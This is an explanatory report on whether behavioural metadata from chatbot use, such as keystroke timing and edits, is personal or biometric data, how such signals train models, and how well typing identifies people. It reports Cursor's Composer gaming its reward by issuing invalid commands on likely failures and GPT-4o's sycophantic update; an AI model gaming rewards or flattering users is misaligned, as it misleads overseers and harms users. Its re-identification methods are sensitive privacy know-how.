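# Whether behavioural metadata from chatbot interactions is personal or biometric data under privacy law

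## What a chatbot can record besides the words

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers typed or spoken messages. A conversation with one leaves the text of the prompts and answers. It can also leave behavioural metadata, which are records of how the person used the chatbot, such as when they typed, how long they paused and which buttons they clicked. Companies can use these records to block automated traffic, and laboratories can use some of them to train AI models. How far privacy law protects the records depends largely on whether they count as personal data, and whether they also count as biometric data.

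The main statute in the European Union is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. It defines biometric data as personal data that comes from technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits and that allows or confirms someone's unique identification. Because the definition includes behavioural traits, data about how someone types could qualify. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

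California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since 2020, uses the term "personal information", which also covers information someone could reasonably link to a household. A few US states have separate, narrower laws on biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and face scans. Illinois passed the best known in 2008.

### The signals

The most detailed signal is the timing of individual keystrokes. Hold time is the time between pressing a key and releasing it, usually around a tenth of a second, and flight time is the time from one key to the next. Together they make up keystroke dynamics, the pattern that some security systems use to recognise a typist. Pauses, such as the wait before the first letter or a stop in the middle of a sentence, are the same kind of data on a coarser scale.

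An edit trace is a record of what a user typed, deleted or changed in a draft prompt or in the model's answer. It includes drafts the user never sends.

After the answer arrives, the user may copy it, regenerate it (ask for another answer to the same prompt), scroll back through it or abandon the chat. Such actions can serve as implicit feedback, which is evidence of a user's preferences drawn from behaviour rather than from a deliberate rating. This evidence is ambiguous, because someone who leaves after one answer may have given up or may have got what they wanted. A thumbs up or down is a deliberate rating, but the time of the click is also metadata.

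### What stays in the browser and what reaches the server

When someone types into a text box on a web page, the browser on their device keeps the letters in memory and makes each key press and release available, with a timestamp, to any script on the page that has registered to receive them. The company's server receives none of this until the page sends it.

In the simplest design, the page sends the text once, when the user submits the prompt. The server then has the prompt, the time it arrived, and the information in an ordinary web request, such as the IP address (the network address of the user's connection) and the type of browser. The server also receives requests to regenerate an answer and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A company can use the times of these requests to work out how long a user waited between steps.

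Key times, deletions, scrolling and copying leave the device only if the developer adds code to the page or app to capture and send them. Programmers call this client-side capture, as opposed to server-side logging, which records the requests that the server receives anyway. What the server receives anyway depends on the product's design. If a chatbot saves drafts automatically, or suggests completions from its server as the user types, the company receives unsent text as part of an ordinary feature. On a phone, the on-screen keyboard is often a separate program that passes finished text to the app, so the app may never receive the time at which a key was released.

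Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT captures typing in the user's browser. *Cloudflare Reads Your React State Before You Can Type* (March 2026), a technical write-up, describes a script called Signal Orchestrator in ChatGPT's web page. The script reportedly monitors key presses, pointer movement, clicks, scrolling and pasting, and keeps 36 properties, including keystroke timing, mouse velocity and idle time. The write-up places the script alongside Turnstile, a tool from the web-security company Cloudflare that checks whether a visitor is a real person with a real browser.

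That is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it comes from a single analysis of code running in the browser. A script that measures typing may send the server every measurement or only a score, and a list of the script's properties doesn't show which. Readers have also questioned other parts of the analysis. In an online discussion under a comment by MyNameIsNickT, one doubted that users cannot type until Cloudflare's check finishes, and pointed out that the article had not demonstrated it.

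A company can also keep a detailed record of how someone typed without keeping any of the words. In *Introducing Precursor*, Cloudflare says that another of its bot-detection tools records keyboard activity as "timing and rhythm", leaves out which keys the visitor pressed, and evaluates the signals as aggregate patterns. A system that saves drafts may instead keep the words and discard the rhythm.

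### How a record attaches to a user

A log of keystroke times usually includes a code that links it to other records. If the user has logged in, the code can lead to the account, and so to a name, an email address or a payment card. If not, the page can recognise the device by storing a cookie, a small file that the browser returns on later visits. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), one use of cookies is to keep preferences across sessions for people who have not logged in. A session code covers only a single visit or conversation.

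These codes are easy to link to other records. A file of typing events may have a session number as its only identifier, while another of the company's tables links that number to an account. An older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* gives "USER12345" as an example of an indirect identifier and lists "probabilistic identifiers", which connect records by likelihood rather than by an exact match.

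### An invented session

In this invented example, a user named Nora is logged in to a chatbot on her laptop and asks a 40-word health question. The log records codes for her account (u-4821), device (d-09) and session (s-77). Times are in minutes and seconds from when she opens the page.

| Time | What Nora does | What reaches the server by default | What capture code could add |
|---|---|---|---|
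| 0:00 | Opens a new chat | The page request, its time, her IP address and login | Mouse movement and scrolling |
| 0:06–0:31 | Types "My hands have started to shake in the mornings before I eat, and the shaking stops after breakfast." | Nothing | The letters; press and release times |
| 0:32–0:44 | Types "My father was diagnosed with Parkinson's at 52." | Nothing | The letters; press and release times |
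| 0:47–0:50 | Deletes the sentence about her father | Nothing | The deleted words; when and how fast she deleted them |
| 0:51–0:59 | Types "Could this be an early sign of" | Nothing | The letters; press and release times |
| 0:59–1:06 | Presses no key for seven seconds | Nothing | The length of the pause and its place in the text |
| 1:06–1:26 | Types "Parkinson's, or is low blood sugar more likely, and which tests should I ask for?" | Nothing | The letters; press and release times |
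| 1:28 | Sends the prompt | The 40 words and the time | The number of deletions and the total typing time |
| 2:03 | Regenerates the answer | The request for a second answer and its time | How far she had scrolled through the first |
| 2:40–3:15 | Copies the second answer into the chatbot's editing pane and deletes its paragraph on Parkinson's | The edited version, if the pane saves to her account | Each change and its time |

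Without capture code, the company knows that the user sent the prompt 88 seconds after opening the page, but not what they did in between. With capture code, it could have more than 400 time stamps for the final prompt alone, because the prompt is 212 characters long and each keystroke has a press and a release.

The sentence Nora typed about her father and then deleted is content. If the code saves it, the company holds her father's diagnosis, which she decided not to share. The timing, twelve seconds of typing and three of deleting, is metadata, and a company could keep it without keeping the sentence.

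The seven-second pause is also metadata, but it reveals more when combined with the text. Suppose the code records only times and positions in the text box, not letters. The company also has the prompt she sent, so it can match the two and see that she paused just before "Parkinson's". Anyone who holds both the text and the metadata can do this, even if the two are stored in separate files.

The last row depends on where Nora edits the answer. The service can track every change she makes in the chatbot's own pane. If she had pasted the answer into a word processor, the chatbot's page could normally have recorded only that she copied it.

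### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI has one privacy policy for Europe and another for everywhere else, and both describe interaction records in the same words. In the US policy, updated in September, and the *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, Log Data includes the time of a request and "how you interact with our Services". Usage Data includes the features people use, "the actions you take" and "when you submit feedback to a model response". Neither policy lists keystrokes, typing speed or unsent drafts among the data OpenAI collects. Under the European policy, OpenAI may also process Log Data and Usage Data to improve its services and conduct research. The example of model training given there concerns content that users share, so the policy's mention of these data types doesn't establish that OpenAI trains models on interaction logs.

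Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, compares the new wording with the old. Under Usage Information, Anthropic lists dates and times of access, browsing history, searches, links clicked, pages viewed and "other information about how you use the Services". Typing is not on the list. The revised text uses the word "biometric" for the facial geometry templates that Anthropic may collect when it checks someone's age or identity.

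When a user rates a Claude response with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?* (2026). If Nora had rated her second answer, Anthropic would have stored the 40-word question along with the rating.

Google's March 2025 notice for Gemini lists chats, shared files and screens, feedback, location and "related product usage information" (Google, 2025). The last phrase is too general to tell whether it covers typing. The wording is also dated, since Google last updated the Gemini privacy page on 26 October (Google, 2026).

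Meta's *Privacy Policy* covers its AI features together with its social networks, under broad headings such as "Your activity and information you provide" and "App, browser and device information". Meta collects some information even about people without an account. The Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, gives more detail on the December 2025 revision. Its *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) lists prompts, responses, the actions users request and their feedback to the AI. A companion piece, *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (2025), also refers to "related metadata". Gizmodo's *Meta's New Privacy Policy Opens Up AI Chats for Targeted Ads* reports that Meta's earlier policy already covered AI conversations and their metadata. The word "metadata" alone could mean the date of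 a message or the rhythm in which someone typed it.

Microsoft revised its privacy statement in September 2026. According to a summary by ConductAtlas (2026), the description of device data now explicitly includes "interactions with our websites and apps". This phrase doesn't mention keystrokes either.

OpenAI's phrase "How you interact with our Services" is broad enough to cover typing rhythm, but it would also fit a company that only counts clicks. It neither establishes that OpenAI logs keystrokes nor promises that it doesn't. A company can settle the matter by naming the practice, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it listed keystroke patterns in its policy in early 2025. The March 2026 write-up gives some reason to think that a script measures typing in the browser for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's wording is consistent with that but doesn't confirm it.

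### Controllers and processors

The GDPR gives the main responsibility for these records to the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data. A processor, such as a hosting company that stores logs, handles data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. For people in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the controller. For everyone else, including people in the United Kingdom, it names OpenAI OpCo, LLC, in San Francisco.

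If Nora uses a personal account, the chatbot company is the controller. The controller is less clear for work accounts. Until July 2026, Anthropic excluded from its policy any personal data it processed on behalf of commercial customers, and identified the customer as the controller of that data. The new wording, as ConductAtlas records it, excludes "content that we process on behalf of customers", and OpenAI uses nearly the same sentence. Read literally, this wording doesn't settle who controls the behavioural metadata from an employee's session. But it may be wrong to infer much from one word, because Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes the July changes as applying only to consumer accounts.

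Under the GDPR, who counts as a controller depends on who actually makes the decisions about the data, and it can differ from one use of the data to the next. An employer may be the controller for the prompts its staff send. If the chatbot company decides by itself to log their typing rhythm and use it for its own purposes, the company is a controller for that log, whatever its role for the prompts.

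## How behavioural signals are used to train models

Companies have described training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, heart reactions, and how programmers respond to suggested code. Training on the details of users' edits, or on how long people take to choose between two answers, so far appears only in research papers. No laboratory has publicly reported training a chatbot on keystroke timing.

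### From a click to a new model

The chatbot service first logs a user's behaviour as events, such as clicks. Engineers compute a feature from each event, for example how soon a click came after the prompt. A rule then turns the feature into a preference label, which marks one answer as better than another, or a single answer as good or bad. Engineers use these labels to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot further.

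The table shows one click from Nora's invented session at each of these stages. A user identifier here means any code that links records of the same person, such as an account number.

| Stage | Nora's click | Is a user identifier technically necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | She regenerates the answer | No. A code for the conversation is enough to tie the click to the answer |
| Derived feature | "Regenerated 35 seconds after sending" | Only to compare her with her own usual behaviour |
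| Preference label | "Second answer better than first" | No |
| Reward model | Gives answers like the second a higher score | Only if the scores depend on who is asking |
| Updated model | Writes more answers like the second | No, unless the company tailors answers to her or keeps her on one version during a live test |

When labels compare two answers, the reward model usually gives each answer a score, and the gap between the scores determines the predicted share of people who prefer the higher-scoring one. In the standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 2 means 88%. The reward model is trained so that its predictions fit the labels. The chatbot then writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the chatbot is trained to make high-scoring answers more likely.

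*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used heart reactions to train a chatbot model. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a heart on an answer, and about 0.1% of its messages get one. The team labelled each answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, then built a set of a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. Each example held the latest prompt, the answer, the label and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The researchers don't list a user identifier among these fields. They trained a small model to predict the chance of a heart, then used its score, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train a larger model. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a low weight in training produced 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and a higher weight produced 28% more.

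The project still needed to recognise users at other points. Before choosing hearts as the signal, the team checked whether users who left hearts were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week, which meant following the same users over time. The live test also assigned each user to one version of the model.

Training a model to suit each person separately requires a user identifier to link that person's conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. They grouped the conversations by user and had a language model summarise each person's history as a "persona", which might record that the person likes answers with statistics. Their reward model scored answers against that persona.

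### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Code completion gives a clearer signal than chat. The editor proposes the next piece of code, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or carries on typing. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a modified plug-in for Continue, a coding assistant, that labels a suggestion as accepted if the programmer presses Tab and as rejected if they make any other edit or ten seconds pass without a Tab. The label serves directly as the reward, so this design needs no reward model, and it does not technically require identifying who pressed the key. The ten-second rule is crude because a programmer who is still reading the suggestion or has stepped away counts as having rejected it.

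Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, describes a commercial system in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues). The company first trained its completion feature, Tab, on real use, then applied a similar method to Composer, its coding model. Code in the user's editor captures interactions, and Cursor's servers convert them into rewards. The company then adjusts the model, tests it for any loss of quality and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

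In live comparisons during work on Composer 1.5, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest for a very large amount of data. Jackson and colleagues call the training objective noisy and say that it takes large batches to see progress. They don't fully list the responses that count towards the reward or say whether the training records include a user identifier. To check whether an edit survives, Cursor must be able to find the same code again later, which requires an identifier for the project but not the programmer's name.

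Cursor also had trouble with reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job better. At first the company discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer then began issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written.

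A company could treat a click on the regenerate button or a repeated prompt as a rejection of the first answer, but people also ask again out of curiosity or to see whether two answers agree. Jin and colleagues found that 4.8% of user messages in WildChat repeated a request without adding anything. Even if all of these were complaints, they didn't show what was wrong with the first answer.

### Learning from edits

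An edit carries more information than a rejection because it shows what the user wanted instead. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework called PRELUDE for learning from the changes people make to a model's drafts. Its method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference behind an edit, such as a liking for short sentences. It stores the description and adds it to the instructions for similar tasks, without changing the model itself. Each description applies to a particular user, so a service with many users would need an identifier to retrieve the right ones.

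CIPHER did better than the alternatives on two tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user in both. Gao and colleagues left trials with real people, and retraining a model on edits, for future work.

In principle, it is simple to retrain a model on a user's edit by treating the original text as the rejected answer and the user's version as the preferred one. However, it is hard to know why the user made the change. Nora may have deleted the Parkinson's paragraph only because it frightened her, but using her edit as a label would push the model towards leaving the disease out.

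Other researchers have applied the same idea to users' follow-up messages. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), the model itself classifies each message as positive or negative feedback, with a neutral option in one version. Jin and colleagues also used the content of the complaint. For example, when a user asked for more detail, a model rewrote its answer to add it, and the two answers became a training example with the rewrite marked as preferred. This raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, though the researchers simulated the users for that test.

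### Response time as a measure of preference

A choice between two answers shows which one a person prefers but not how strongly. The time taken to choose may indicate the strength of the preference, because people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one answer.

Psychologists often describe such choices with the drift-diffusion model. The person's evidence starts at zero and varies randomly, but on average it drifts towards the better option at a speed *v* equal to the difference in value between the two options. The person picks the first option if the evidence reaches a threshold *a*, and the second if it reaches −*a*. A cautious person has a high threshold. When the options are close in value, the drift is slow, so the decision usually takes longer.

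Count each choice of the first option as +1 and each choice of the second as −1. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, start from two known results about the averages over many repeats:

- average choice = tanh(*av*)
- average decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*)

The function tanh rises from 0 and flattens out just below 1. It cancels when the first line is divided by the second, which leaves

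average choice ÷ average decision time = *v*/*a*

If a person's threshold stays the same, the ratio is therefore proportional to the difference in value. The next table shows this for a threshold of 2, with times in seconds.

| Difference in value (*v*) | Times the person picks the first option, out of 1,000 | Average choice | Average decision time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 881 | 0.762 | 3.05 | 0.25 |
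| 1.0 | 982 | 0.964 | 1.93 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 998 | 0.995 | 1.33 | 0.75 |

Between the last two rows, only 16 choices in 1,000 change, while the average decision time falls by almost a third. The choices alone therefore barely distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one. Li and colleagues tested the method in simulations fitted to three datasets of people's real choices and response times. Adding response times consistently reduced errors in finding the option a person liked best.

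The formula is harder to apply to chatbot answers because it needs the time spent deciding, and a log normally holds the total, which includes reading. If reading takes 20 seconds and the company can't separate it out, the ratio becomes 0.033 in the first row and 0.047 in the last, so a threefold difference in value looks like a difference of about 40%. Li and colleagues found that leaving such extra time in did little harm, but their data didn't come from people comparing long answers. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, point out that with language the extra time may depend on the text. Their method, which is less sensitive to errors in estimating response times, beat choice-only training on a large set of image pairs. But they generated both the choices and the times with a drift-diffusion model, so the test can't show whether real people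 behave that way.

People also differ in how quickly they decide. With a value difference of 1, someone with a threshold of 2 takes 1.9 seconds on average and someone with a threshold of 3 takes 3.0 seconds, although their preferences are equally strong. There are two ways to deal with this, and they have different consequences for privacy.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares each person's response times only with that person's other response times. Its method needs an identifier while sorting the choices into groups, but can discard it afterwards. The method in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) needs no identifier, even if each person makes only one choice, but it assumes that everyone has the same threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a theoretical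 argument that response times can help a reward model adapt to kinds of people not represented in its training data, which choices alone cannot always do.

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on data from 98 people, who made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger sum later. They scored how closely the estimated preferences matched the group's average, with 1 being a perfect match. Using response times gave 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The improvement was small, and these decisions are much simpler than comparing two essays.

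The most directly relevant result for chatbots comes from Kaufmann and colleagues, who found that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. The workers also had to rate and justify their choices, and the time this took may have obscured the time they spent deciding. Using agreement among the workers as a signal, however, raised the reward model's score on a standard benchmark by 3.0 percentage points.

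Echenique and colleagues note that standard datasets for aligning language models don't yet record response times. Even if they did, these methods would use only a single duration for each choice, not the hundreds of keystroke times that a typed prompt can produce.

### How noisy feedback from real chats is

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied WildChat and a second public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, gathered from a website where people compare anonymous models. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback on the previous answer, and little of it was praise.

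This feedback was difficult to recognise automatically. Two human annotators agreed well on which messages contained any (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used for larger samples, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and about 39% of the messages it flagged had none. A company that relied on a classifier like this would have many wrong labels. Newer models may well classify messages more accurately, but the company would still need to establish whether users' reactions were a good guide to quality.

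Praise was an especially unreliable signal. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and in the LMSYS data many were attempts to get the model to break its safety rules, with users praising it for complying.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints, either with the complaint in view or from scratch, and trained two small models on 20,000 conversations of each kind. For Vicuna-7B with WildChat data, including the complaint raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, from 6.38 to 6.86. It lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, from 28.0 to 23.4. The WildBench score of the second model, Mistral-7B, fell much further, from 51.7 to 31.8.

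Jin and colleagues got better results from the same source. Their persona-based model won 77.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, more than any alternative they tried. They kept only high-quality prompts and discarded rewrites that scored below the original answer, and they describe this filtering as essential. The filtering scores came from an existing reward model, so the improvement can't be credited to users' behaviour alone.

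People's deliberate choices are inconsistent too. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Some of the inconsistency in behavioural data must therefore come from people themselves, so better logging wouldn't remove it.

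### When the signal rewards the wrong thing

With enough data, random errors tend to cancel out. A consistent bias doesn't, and more training on it makes the model worse.

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained chatbots on signs of engagement, such as whether the user replied and how long the conversation lasted. Annotators preferred several of the resulting models to the baseline. But the signals that favoured longer conversations also tended to produce more controversial or unfriendly messages, perhaps because people reply to provocative messages. A signal that combined length with signs of joy cut controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

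People rarely leave a heart reaction when a chatbot refuses a request, so Meta's reward model sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals. Han and colleagues also found that giving hearts too much weight in training led the model to end its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". As that weight increased, helpfulness scores fell further, and safety scores also fell.

The best-known failure was an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its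 main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company thinks they probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gives no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. Users give ratings deliberately, so ratings should be easier to interpret than implicit feedback.

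The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But when a model has been trained to please users, testing whether users are pleased is likely to miss this kind of fault. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It later committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user data looked good.

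## How well typing behaviour identifies a person

Suppose Nora logs out, opens a private browser window and asks a second question. No account code or cookie links the two sessions, but if the page records her keystrokes, the company could try to recognise her typing. How likely the company is to succeed matters in law, because data without a name can still be personal data if someone could realistically use it to single her out.

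### From keystrokes to a template

A recognition system starts from the hold time of each key and the flight time from one key to the next. Definitions of flight time vary slightly, and *Type2Branch* (González, Stragapede and colleagues, 2024) measures it from press to press. The table uses the same definition for the first four letters of "hands" in Nora's prompt, with invented times in milliseconds after she opened the page.

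| Key | Pressed | Released | Hold time | Flight time from the previous letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 6,750 | 6,846 | 96 | |
| a | 6,968 | 7,079 | 111 | 218 |
| n | 7,213 | 7,301 | 88 | 245 |
| d | 7,395 | 7,499 | 104 | 182 |

For the letter "a", the hold time is 7,079 − 6,968 = 111 and the flight time is 6,968 − 6,750 = 218.

To recognise Nora later, a system needs a template, a stored summary of how she usually types. A very simple one would hold her average flight times, for example 210 milliseconds from "h" to "a", 250 from "a" to "n" and 190 from "n" to "d". The new sample differs from these by 8, 5 and 8 milliseconds. Squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root gives a distance of about 12. A stranger with flight times of 150, 180 and 260 would be at a distance of about 116. If the system accepts anything below 50, it accepts Nora and rejects the stranger.

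People are harder to identify when they type freely, because they type different words each time and their rhythm varies. A 1997 system that relied on averages classified 90% of samples correctly when people typed set text but only 23% when they typed freely, according to *TypeNet* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020).

TypeNet itself is a neural network. It takes a run of keystrokes, with the key and four timings for each, and turns it into a list of 128 numbers. In training, the researchers gave it pairs of samples and calculated a penalty from the distance *d* between the two lists:

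- same typist: *d*²/2
- different typists: (1.5 − *d*)²/2, or zero once *d* reaches 1.5

At a distance of 0.5, two samples from the same person add 0.125 to the total penalty, while two from different people add 0.5. Reducing the total penalty therefore moves samples from the same person closer together and samples from different people further apart. The trained network also works on people who weren't in the training data. Each person's template is the set of lists for a few of their earlier samples, and the system averages a new sample's distances from those lists. A chatbot company could therefore enrol a new user without any further training.

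### Verification and identification

Verification compares a typing sample with one person's template to check that the right person is typing, while identification compares it with many templates to find out who is typing. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (Morales, Acien and colleagues, 2020) describes these as one-to-one and one-to-many comparisons. A bank uses verification when it checks a customer's typing at login. Identification is much harder, and a company would need it to find out which of its users is behind Nora's private window.

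A verification system can wrongly accept a stranger, called a false match, or wrongly reject the right person, called a false non-match. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The equal error rate is the value of both error rates at the threshold where they are equal. At an equal error rate of 3%, the system accepts 3% of strangers' samples and rejects 3% of genuine ones.

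### Results from the large studies

Most of the large-scale evidence comes from an online typing test run by Aalto University in Finland. About 168,000 people each typed 15 English sentences on a desktop or laptop keyboard, producing 136 million keystrokes. They read each sentence of up to 70 characters, memorised it and typed it as quickly and accurately as they could. The sentences varied, but participants did not compose them. A later phone version had 37,370 participants, according to the survey *Keystroke Dynamics* (2023).

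Earlier studies had rarely tested more than a few hundred people. Acien and colleagues trained TypeNet on 68,000 of the Aalto typists and tested it on others. With five earlier samples per person and 50 keystrokes per sample, the equal error rate among 1,000 people was 4.8%. When they tested 100,000 people, the error rate rose by less than 5% in relative terms.

The Keystroke Verification Challenge then gave research teams a common test on the same data. Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *KVC-onGoing*, compared eight entries on 15,000 desktop typists and 5,000 phone typists. The winner in both categories was Type2Branch, the system that González and colleagues built. These are its results with one threshold for everybody:

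| Measure | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rate | 3.33% | 3.61% |
| Genuine samples rejected when 1% of strangers pass | 11.96% | 17.44% |
| Genuine samples rejected when 0.1% of strangers pass | 44.17% | 63.62% |

The other entries had equal error rates between about 4% and 12%. The winner's desktop accuracy varied by group and was lowest for women aged 45 to 79 (94.4%) and highest for men aged 18 to 26 (96.8%).

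González and colleagues report much lower equal error rates, 0.77% on desktop and 1.03% on phones, when each person has a separate threshold. I expect a company to do worse, because the researchers chose each person's threshold using the same scores they then used to evaluate the system.

Everyone in the Aalto test also typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device, so the results can't show how well a system would recognise Nora a month later or on another keyboard. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) covers eight weeks of typing set text and mentions no earlier test of how a TypeNet-style model's accuracy on such text changes as the template ages.

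González and colleagues also adapted Type2Branch to several smaller collections and tested it on ten people from each. With separate thresholds, the desktop model's equal error rates ranged from 1.6% to 9.1%. The highest rate was for Clarkson II, which contains free typing from natural computer use and is probably the closest of these collections to chatbot use. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and the rate for another free-typing collection was 3.9%. Still, the 0.77% figure is a poor guide to what a chatbot company could achieve.

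### A small error rate among a million people

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and its matching system has a false-match rate of 3%. If the company compares the private session with every user's template, about 30,000 strangers will match. Nora will probably match too, but the chance of picking her at random from the matches is about 1 in 31,000. At the strictest setting in the challenge, a false-match rate of 0.1%, about 1,000 strangers would match, but the system would miss the real typist 44% of the time on desktop.

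The company could instead rank the candidates and pick the closest. Morales and colleagues tried this with a TypeNet model, using five samples from an "anonymous" typist and ten from each candidate. Five samples of 50 keystrokes are about as much typing as Nora did for her first question. The researchers then removed candidates from other countries and repeated the test.

| Candidates | Right person ranked first | After filtering by country |
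|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.4% | 52.6% |
| 10,000 | 8.1% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 1.8% | 10.9% |

Verification accuracy barely fell as Acien and colleagues added people, because each test still compared a typing sample with one person's template. Identification gets harder with each added candidate, because a stranger's template may match the sample more closely than the right person's does. Even so, a 1.8% success rate among 100,000 people is 1,800 times better than guessing, and Morales and colleagues found that typing alone could cut the list of candidates by more than 90%.

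Newer systems would presumably do better. In its most impressive result, Type2Branch ranked the right desktop typist first 98% of the time, but there were only 21 samples to choose from, so guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. The challenge has no equivalent test with thousands of candidates.

Ordinary technical data can reduce the number of candidates much faster than better typing recognition can. The candidate numbers in this example are invented, and the false-match rate is again 3%.

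| What candidates share with the private session | Candidates | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1,000,000 | 30,000 |
| Time zone | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Time zone, device type and browser | 2,000 | 60 |
| All of these and the IP address | 5 | 0.12 |

If the five people in the last row are equally likely to be typing, a match with Nora's template is correct about 89% of the time. These filters help only if Nora is using her usual laptop and connection. The false-match rate could also be higher among people who resemble each other, such as family members.

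If a session code leads to Nora's account, the company doesn't need to analyse her typing. If it doesn't, the code still links everything she types in the private window, which gives the system a larger sample to compare.

### What makes recognition harder

Longer prompts make recognition more accurate, but the gain is small beyond about 70 keystrokes. With one earlier sample per person, TypeNet's equal error rate was 9.5% for 30 keystrokes, 7.1% for 70 and 7.0% for 150. Adding earlier samples helped more, and at 50 keystrokes each, going from one to ten cut the rate from 7.6% to 3.7%. A user's history of ordinary prompts is therefore more useful to a recognition system than one very long prompt.

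In *Recurrent neural network-based user authentication for freely typed keystroke data* (2018), the best method had an equal error rate of at most 7% on samples of ten keystrokes, the length of a reply such as "yes please", using 500 earlier keystrokes as the reference. The other methods had error rates above 20%.

Pasting a prompt leaves at most the keystrokes of the paste command, and dictation leaves none. Autocorrect inserts letters the user didn't type. Stragapede and colleagues didn't analyse its effect, partly because many participants hadn't completed the questionnaire about their devices. Phones can also supply faulty data. The *Keystroke Dynamics* survey notes that many phones in the Aalto test recorded the press and release of a key at the same moment, or didn't record which key it was. The challenge excluded corrupted data, so its phone results may be better than those in everyday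 use.

Changing devices should make recognition harder too, but the evidence is thin. Erwin-Martinetti and Belman (2025), in *Inter-Device User Keystroke Analysis*, matched people across desktop and phone keyboards with up to 98% accuracy, but tested only 37 users. *Spotting Fake Profiles in Social Networks via Keystroke Dynamics* describes a test on 468 posts by 26 people on Facebook, Instagram and X. The best model's accuracy on Facebook was 91.6% when allowed one candidate and 100% when allowed up to five. Morales and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy would fall sharply with thousands of candidates.

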